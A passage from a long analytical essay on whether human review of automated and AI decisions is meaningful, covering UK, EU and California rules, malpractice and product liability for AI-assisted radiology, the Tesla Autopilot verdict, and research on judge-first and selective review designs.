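AI agents make these tests harder to apply because one outcome can depend on many small automated choices. In October 2026, the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations handle this and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says that organisations have to assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions may not be meaningful. Mike argues that a series of automated steps can together fall under the EU's Article 22. The decorator's loan officer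 is involved only at the end, so a regulator could decide that her approval comes too late to count as meaningful.

The ICO's tests still appear to be in draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected final guidance "later this year". Legal 500's article of 9 November mentions future guidance and a forthcoming code of practice but no final version. Mondaq reports that the code should take effect in 2027 and that courts will have to take it into account, which gives it more force than guidance.

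### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on the same day as the draft. *Recruitment rewired* reports on discussions with more than 30 employers about how they used automated tools in hiring, and concludes that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

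The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, describes how one employer used software to screen job candidates. The software rated candidates red, amber or green, and managers could open each person's answers. Managers were trained to review every score, but they concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked on each one. A person may still have chosen the successful candidates in the same hiring round.

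These findings come from employers who volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them or look at what happened to candidates. Volunteers may be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. But the report doesn't give the number of employers behind the word "many", and managers could have had good reasons for some quick rejections.

Organisations' own descriptions are even less reliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, cites surveys in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. It also reports that 55% of AI uses in UK finance involve automated decision-making but only 2% are fully autonomous. The ICO defines automated decision-making as having no meaningful human involvement, so the 55% figure must use a looser definition. The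 assessment suggests that few firms report automated decisions because many systems keep some human involvement, but the recruitment findings suggest that some of that involvement would fail the ICO's test.

British employers can now lawfully have someone properly consider each candidate, or let software decide and provide safeguards, including notice and an appeal process. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that an employer may reject a low-scoring application before any recruiter sees it, if the employer has a valid reason and the safeguards are in place. Employers therefore have less reason to pretend that a person decides. Under the EU's rule, admitting that software decides could make the decision unlawful.

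### California's version of the threshold

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that use a similar threshold. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A company is not covered if a human is involved, which requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

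These conditions are close to the ICO's, but the consequences differ. A company that falls under the California rules must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. Companies that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

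Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. Under that wording, a company that relied heavily on a score could not have avoided the rules by adding a reviewer, even one who did a genuine review. The regulator dropped the wording after businesses complained that it would cover too many ordinary tools. The concern was valid, but under the narrower wording, whether the rules apply depends on the quality of the review, which outsiders can rarely see.

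### Europe's duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

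Awareness is a weak requirement, because warnings made little difference in the research Green reviewed or in the European Commission's experiment. A developer might meet this part of Article 14 by adding a paragraph to the manual, without changing anyone's behaviour.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement could prove the most useful, because an employer that gives a recruiter 300 candidates an hour to review has arguably not supported her, whatever her formal authority. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough.

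Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each independently accepts 40% of false matches, both will accept only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The figure could be close to 40% if the second person sees that the first has agreed, or if both find the same bad photograph convincing. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although these authorities are some of the technology's most likely users.

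None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law. In the meantime, employers in the EU are still subject to the threshold rule in Article 22 of the GDPR.

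### Duties to decide

Some laws go further and require a person to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

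That last requirement makes the Act harder to satisfy with just a signature than the rules on automated decisions are. The Act names the evidence the decision-maker has to consider, so an investigator can begin by checking whether that evidence was on the screen. A doctor who had only two codes and a coverage policy could not have considered the patient's history. The Act also covers any "software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is not AI. But the Act can't ensure that a doctor who has the full file reads it. An investigator would still need records of how long the doctor had the file open or what the doctor wrote.

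California's legislature passed a similar rule for firing, Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. That ban alone would have been a threshold rule, open to the usual evasion. But the bill also required employers that relied mainly on the system to have a human reviewer examine its output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a manager's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its requirements were too broad.

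The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which was updated in January 2023, requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and permits such weapons under certain conditions. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding, the military must test them realistically, and commanders must use them with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

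Under this policy, human judgement can consist of choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon. Critics can fairly object that the word "appropriate" lets the department set its own standard. Defenders can answer that a soldier with two seconds to approve an interception adds little judgement, while an official who reviews the test results beforehand may add a lot. By contrast, under British data protection guidance, nothing a person does at the design stage counts as human involvement. The two differ partly because the directive is meant to control how a weapon behaves across many uses, while data protection law is meant to protect a particular person from a decision that nobody considered.

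### Ten seconds per candidate

Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts, the numbers in one of the ICO's examples. Software scores each candidate's written answers and rates them red, amber or green. A recruiter sees the rating, can open the answers and the CV, and may put anyone through to the next stage. She has ten seconds per candidate, about 28 hours in total. Five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks.

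One applicant has never had a job but has run a youth football club for three years. The software gives him a red rating because his answers contain no examples from a workplace. The recruiter would have to read his answers to see that he might be a good trainee, but she clicks "reject" after seeing only the red rating.

| Rule | Does her review count? | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
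| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because she has no time to consider the relevant data | It needs one of the three exceptions, plus safeguards |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No, under the ICO's draft tests | It may continue if it provides the four safeguards |
| California's privacy rules | Probably not, because she analyses nothing except the rating | It must give notice and explanations, and allow an opt-out unless an exception applies |
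| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Unclear, because the Act sets no minimum time | It must show that she has the competence, authority and support to oversee the tool |

She has full authority under all four, but that is not enough under the first three. The applicant's rejection is important enough for these rules to apply, since they all cover access to employment. The results would be different if the software had rejected him for lacking the legal right to work in the country. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that such a filter only enforces a fixed rule that a person has already set, so its result is not a "decision".

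Failing the EU's test would not necessarily make the rejection unlawful. In their 2017 guidelines, the European regulators accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need to automate its first sift, and that the contract exception could then apply. A company with 10,000 applications could try that argument, but it would have to show that no less intrusive method was practical, tell candidates what it was doing, and give the rejected applicant a way to reach a person who could reconsider. If the argument succeeded, the recruiter's ten-second review would have no legal value, and the company could use the 28 hours to hear about 330 appeals at five minutes each.

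California also has an exception for hiring. A company does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess how well people could do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Disputes would then focus on the software's accuracy rather than the recruiter's role, as Green would prefer.

The average of ten seconds may also hide large differences in how long the recruiter spends on each candidate. If the recruiter spends 73 seconds on each of the 1,000 green candidates and three seconds on each of the other 9,000, the average is still ten. Because the ICO's tests apply to each candidate separately, some green candidates might then get a review that counts as human involvement, but the football organiser and the other red and amber candidates would not.

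More time would help only if the recruiter used it. If the company hired enough recruiters to allow five minutes per candidate, but they still clicked through the reds in three seconds each, nothing would change for the rejected candidates. If one of them complained, the company would have to show what its recruiters did, as Uber had to in Amsterdam. Records that they opened the answers and wrote a reason specific to the candidate would be useful evidence. Results from a seeded-error test would be stronger evidence.

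## Who is legally liable when an approved decision does harm

When a regulator fines a company for a token review, the people harmed by the decision don't receive the money. To get compensation, they usually have to sue, and it is often unclear whether the reviewer, the reviewer's employer or the developer of the system should pay.

Suppose a woman with a persistent cough has a chest scan at an American hospital. The hospital's AI marks nothing suspicious and drafts a report that her lungs are clear. A radiologist signs it. Fourteen months later, a second doctor finds a tumour that has grown too large for surgery, and sees a faint shadow in the same place on the first scan. The patient sues the radiologist, the hospital and the AI's developer.

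### The claim against the radiologist

A patient who sues a radiologist has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her injury. German law requires much the same, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

The radiologist's signature helps the plaintiff most in proving that he owed her a duty of care. By signing, he accepted responsibility for interpreting the scan, so he can't easily argue that the AI interpreted it.

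The radiologist's signature proves much less about whether he breached his duty of care. The law doesn't expect him to find every tumour, only to take the care that a reasonably competent colleague would take. Expert witnesses will disagree about whether such a colleague would have noticed this one, and they will all know it is there when they look at the scan. The hospital's computer log may be better evidence than the signature. If he had the scan open for eight seconds, he probably didn't examine it properly, whereas four minutes would suggest that he made an honest mistake.

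The signature does not help the patient prove causation. She has to show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome, although some American states also compensate people for a lost chance of recovery. If the tumour was already untreatable, even a very careless reading may not have caused an injury that the court can compensate.

AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. In radiology, 71.3% of claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology cases since 2010 was $344,197.

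### How jurors treat the AI's opinion

The radiologist might argue that the AI missed the tumour too, so it must have been hard to see. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how well such arguments work. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case. The table, with figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, shows how many sided with the patient.

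| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the second row, which is closest to the missed tumour, the AI's agreement made no reliable difference, so it gave the radiologist no defence by itself. The agreement helped more when jurors also learned that the AI rarely missed anything, perhaps because an error seems more forgivable if a good system made it too.

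Jurors were harshest when the AI had found the problem and the radiologist had not. This is partly reasonable, since a doctor who has been warned has less excuse for missing something. But many jurors seem to have assumed that the warning was reliable. When they learned that half of the AI's alerts were false, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, though it fell much less in the cancer case.

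A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI alert will probably be in a worse legal position than if the hospital had never bought the AI. If he accepts a false alert, the patient usually has another test, which is much less likely to end in a lawsuit. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept alerts he thinks are false. With half of the alerts false, a radiologist who accepted them all would recall one healthy patient for each sick one.

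The incentive to agree with the AI is weaker when it clears a scan. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong "clear" result was about as exposed to liability as one who used no AI, so fear of a lawsuit still gives radiologists a reason to look for tumours the AI missed.

Tacconelli and colleagues found a more general advantage for doctors who agree with AI when choosing a treatment. In 2023 and 2024, they asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of lay jurors.

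The Americans rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale, and they rated either dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The standard dose scored 5.45 when the AI recommended it and 5.03 when the AI recommended the other dose. The non-standard dose scored 5.16 and 4.74. The German physicians rated the non-standard dose about three-quarters of a point higher when the AI recommended it, but for the standard dose the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

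The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 people, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants in all of these studies read a short description of a case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then deliberate together, which could reduce or increase the AI's influence.

How a radiologist uses AI also affects whether jurors find him liable. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result, but only 53% did if he had read it both before and after seeing the result. The team used the same hypothetical case as in its earlier study, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In that case the AI had found the abnormality, so nobody knows whether a second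 reading would also help a radiologist when the AI had missed it, as AJMC (2026) points out.

It's also unclear whether reading the scan twice would catch more tumours. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who judged each recording before seeing the AI's advice were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. A second reading adopted for legal protection might leave a hospital's error rate unchanged.

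### What a lawyer's signature promises

A radiologist who misses a tumour can argue that he read the scan carefully, but a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has almost no equivalent defence.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a document in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Bankruptcy courts have a nearly identical rule. A lawyer who files invented cases without checking them violates the rule whether a chatbot or a junior colleague invented them, so the court doesn't have to work out how the AI made the mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them when challenged. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools.

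Firms with elaborate checks can make the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case involving Prince Global Holdings. It contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Andrew Dietderich, who helps lead the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge ten days later and admitted that the firm had not followed its own protocols. Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026) points out that a second review had also failed.

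The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out about 42 inaccuracies in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. The opposing lawyers had a strong motive to look up the citations, but Sullivan & Cromwell could have looked them up too. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission discussion platform, therefore goes too far in treating the episode as proof that no human review can catch AI errors.

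Holding the signer responsible is fair here because a lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case exists. A radiologist, by contrast, has no database in which to look up whether a shadow is a tumour. The threat of sanctions still has not stopped lawyers and litigants from citing invented cases. Mukunda writes that one database of these incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small firms and people without a lawyer. Some of that growth may come from courts and researchers looking harder for such filings.

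### The claim against the hospital

The patient can make two claims against the hospital. An employer is generally liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, so if she proves the radiologist was negligent, she doesn't have to prove that anyone else at the hospital was. His signature helps her because it connects the error to a particular employee. But many American radiologists work for independent practices, and if he does, the hospital may argue that he was not its employee.

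She can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it gave the radiologist too many scans to read or never tested the AI on the hospital's own scans. His signature makes this claim harder, because the hospital can point out that a qualified doctor examined the scan and could have corrected the report. To answer that, she needs evidence about his whole working day, such as how many scans he had to sign and how long he usually spent on each.

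American courts often decide whether someone took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses the "Learned Hand formula", which treats a party as negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm, and L the size of the loss. Suppose three more minutes on each scan would cost the hospital $10 and would find one otherwise missed tumour in every 5,000 scans. If the loss from a missed tumour is about $344,000, the average radiology payment, then P × L is about $69 per scan. That is more than the $10 burden, so the hospital should have allowed the extra time.

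The radiologist could not have taken the same precaution by himself. With 100 scans a day, three more minutes on each would add five hours to his shift.

### The claim against the developer

The patient could bring a product liability claim against the developer. She would have to prove that the AI was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. American courts have not settled whether software by itself counts as a "product", so the developer may first dispute whether these rules apply.

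Florida courts, for example, use two tests for a product defect, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

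One missed tumour alone meets neither test, because even a very good detector misses some. The patient would have a better case if she could show that the AI often missed small tumours near the heart, and that the developer could have made it warn radiologists about that area. But the developer would hold most of the evidence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field, adds that opaque systems make it hard to show what caused an error.

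The radiologist's signature lets the developer argue in its defence that the AI was only an aid and that the radiologist's failure caused the harm. The patient can reply that a draft marked "clear" makes doctors less likely to look closely, and that the developer should have foreseen this. Courts may prefer the developer's argument. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare.

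### A jury that blamed the driver and Tesla

A court can hold both the person supervising an automated system and its manufacturer liable for the same harm. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot, which helps steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

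Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, they alleged that Tesla gave inadequate warnings and that Autopilot had three design defects: drivers could activate it on roads Tesla hadn't designed it for, it did too little to keep them attentive, and it neither alerted McGee nor braked for the obstacles ahead.

The evidence about attention is the most relevant to other kinds of human review. Autopilot switched off if a driver kept ignoring the car's warnings to pay attention, but the driver could turn it back on by putting the car into park and then into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Autopilot switched off for this reason 23 times in the three months McGee owned the car, including once on the journey that ended in the crash. Tesla's software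 had repeatedly detected that McGee was not supervising it, but still let him continue using it. The judge's pre-trial opinion also mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, which implies that the jury put the victims' total loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

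Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. Supporting Tesla, the Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that punitive damages are wrong when a company followed industry standards and someone else was mainly at fault. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That would cap punitive damages at about $128 million.

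The victims answered that the jury had enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Curley reported on 9 November that Tesla was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can owe a large sum even when the jury thinks the human supervisor was mostly at fault, but it is a single verdict under appeal and doesn't establish how other juries will divide the blame. In Tempe, by contrast, criminal liability fell on the operator. It also mattered that the victims in Key Largo were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that, in most states, a driver who was 67% responsible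 for his own injuries would have recovered nothing. The patient with the tumour is more like the bystanders, because she had no part in reviewing the AI's work.

### Europe's new rules for defective products

If the patient had her scan in the EU, a new Product Liability Directive could help her sue the developer. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume the AI was defective if the developer refuses.

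Htin describes a further presumption that applies when an AI is so complicated that a victim would find it excessively difficult to explain how it caused the harm. The court must then presume that it did, unless the developer proves otherwise. The directive also requires the victim to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. So the patient couldn't win just by pointing out that neural networks are hard to understand, but she might win with evidence that the AI had missed similar tumours in other patients.

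The radiologist's signature is also less useful to the developer under the directive. When a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the developer's liability to the victim is not reduced. Suppose the patient's loss is €1 million and a court finds the developer responsible for a third of it. Under the approach in *Benavides*, the developer would pay about €330,000. Under the directive, it could have to pay the full €1 million, then try to recover some of it from the radiologist or the hospital under national law.

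The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. The decorator who was wrongly refused a loan couldn't claim compensation under it, because he lost only money and opportunities.

He might have benefited from a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, seeing no prospect of agreement. Claims that a hospital or bank organised its human review badly therefore still depend on each country's ordinary negligence law. In some cases, it may be easier to prove that the AI was defective than that the review was badly organised.

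### Contracts that require a human review

A developer can try to protect itself by making the customer responsible for checking. For example, the hospital's contract might require a qualified radiologist to examine every scan independently, and the hospital to reimburse the developer for any claim that arises because nobody did.

The patient never signed this contract, so she can still sue the developer. If the court orders the developer to pay her $1 million, the developer can demand that money from the hospital. The developer bears whatever the hospital can't pay, and the hospital can contest the demand if a defect would have misled even a careful radiologist. In the EU, the developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient under the Product Liability Directive, but it can still agree with the hospital on how to divide the cost.

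The clause can also help the developer in the patient's own lawsuit, as evidence that it never meant anyone to rely on the AI alone. But a product has to be reasonably safe in foreseeable use, and a developer may know that its customers' radiologists have only seconds to review each scan. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without crossing traffic, and a jury still held Tesla partly liable for a crash on a road that didn't fit that description.

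The clause can be legally risky for the hospital. By signing it, the hospital promises an independent reading of every scan. If its managers then schedule so many scans that nobody can keep the promise, the patient's lawyers can use the contract as evidence that the hospital knew what proper care required.

### Judging the whole arrangement

Htin wants courts to pay more attention to how organisations set up human oversight, so that reviewers do not become moral crumple zones. He proposes three changes to how courts decide negligence claims:

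- A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of checking an AI without designing the work around what people can do, or without training them to recognise the AI's failures.
- If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer had been negligent, unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
- Both would have to monitor the system after its release and report serious failures and near misses, which would give courts better estimates of P.

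In the tumour case, the court would look at the hospital's schedule, its training and its tests of the AI before deciding how much to blame the radiologist. A patient can already sue a hospital for negligence, so the main change would be in what counts as proof. The radiologist could still be liable if he had time to read the scan but didn't.

Htin overstates the difficulty of applying the Learned Hand formula to an AI that detects patterns people can't see. He argues that the formula breaks down because the burden of verifying the AI's output "approaches infinity". That is true only if the precaution is to have a doctor verify each result by eye. The hospital could instead test the AI on old scans from patients whose later diagnoses are known, at a cost that a court can estimate.

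Htin's proposed defence for developers would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. He cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow the US government's AI risk framework. The defence gives companies a clear target, but like the checklists for the EU's AI Act, it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch.

Courts could ask for test results, such as how many planted tumours the radiologists found. To avoid discouraging hospitals from testing, courts would also have to hold it against a hospital if it had run no tests, much as the Amsterdam court held a lack of evidence against Uber.

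Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages even if it took reasonable care. He worries that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development, and Tesla's supporters make a similar argument about *Benavides*. The two approaches overlap, since the risk-utility test also depends on whether the developer could reasonably have made a safer design. For the patient, the main difference is whose conduct she has to investigate. A product claim can succeed without any evidence of what happened in the hospital, but it won't give the hospital a reason to reduce the radiologist's 100 scans a day.

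## Making review effective, moving it, or removing it

An organisation whose reviewers catch few errors can make the review effective, move the reviewers' time to work that does more good, or remove the step and take responsibility for the system's decisions itself. The best choice depends mainly on how often the system is wrong and why reviewers miss its errors.

### Repairing the review

The simplest fix is to limit caseloads so that reviewers have time to check each case properly. The organisation must then choose openly between hiring more reviewers and checking fewer cases.

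Extra time achieves little if reviewers see only the system's summary. The Allegheny County screeners caught faulty risk scores partly because they had heard the calls and could open the original records. A bank could likewise give its loan officer the decorator's bank statements for the full year and link each claim in the agent's summary to the entries behind it. People are more likely to check claims when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research covering five studies and 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when verifying an answer took less effort than working it out alone.

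Reviewers also need to be able to reject the AI's decisions without being penalized. In the earlier example, a reviewer who wanted to avoid criticism would override only when about 95% sure the AI was wrong, because a supervisor checked every override but few approvals. If the supervisor checked the same share of both, that threshold would fall to about 50%. Requiring written reasons for overrides but not for approvals raises the threshold again.

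The organisation needs a standard for judging whether a repair has worked. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. A required approval should meet the first of these standards, because without the reviewer the AI's proposal would take effect.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors have long used "cognitive forcing functions", such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to interrupt hasty judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to decisions made with AI. The advice that reviewers should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's owes much to its experiment, though the paper cites an earlier one that also found a benefit.

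In the experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

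When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing designs found the right one 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered just under half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having people judge first works better than making them wait.

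Across all the meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would alone have added nearly five points overall, so participants probably also rejected more of its correct suggestions. In the break-even formula, forcing seems to have raised both c and w. The two effects roughly cancelled out with this AI, but the same changes would lower accuracy with an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases.

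Forcing also reduced user acceptance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets staff choose the screen they prefer may therefore get the less effective one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are less encouraging. In the 2026 heart-sound trial, doctors who judged first did no better overall and did worse once the AI had failed completely. *AI Watchdog* cites another experiment with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. An organisation should therefore test a judge-first design on its own reviewers before relying on it.

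Judging first may still be worth the time for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. People also give their first answers without seeing the system's, so an organisation that records them steadily collects cases in which a person and the system independently reached different answers.

### What reviewers want from the job

Reviewers asked to design their own job do not choose to approve every case. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading everything themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored or useless.

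The participants then designed a better screen. All four groups sorted or filtered the answers so that a reviewer could focus on certain ones, such as those with no marks or full marks, those that left a student just short of passing, and those where the AI was least confident. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject decision for each test and left only a button to finish the whole task. That turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop, but at least the log no longer implies that somebody approved every grade.

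The 12 participants were aged 20 to 32, and nobody measured whether their designs would catch more errors. Some concentrated on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, so an organisation should not leave the choice of cases entirely to its reviewers.

### Reviewing only some cases

Selective review sends people only the cases where the system is uncertain or a mistake would do serious harm. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a version proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. His team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar would have the AI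 read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure.

This works only if the system tends to be right when it is confident. The bank's agent might be very confident about refusing the decorator, because three winter months of statements clearly show too little income. His case would then never reach a person. A bank should therefore also have people review cases with features that have caused errors before, such as seasonal income, and a random sample of the cases in which the agent is confident.

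### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for moving human effort comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard reading without AI.

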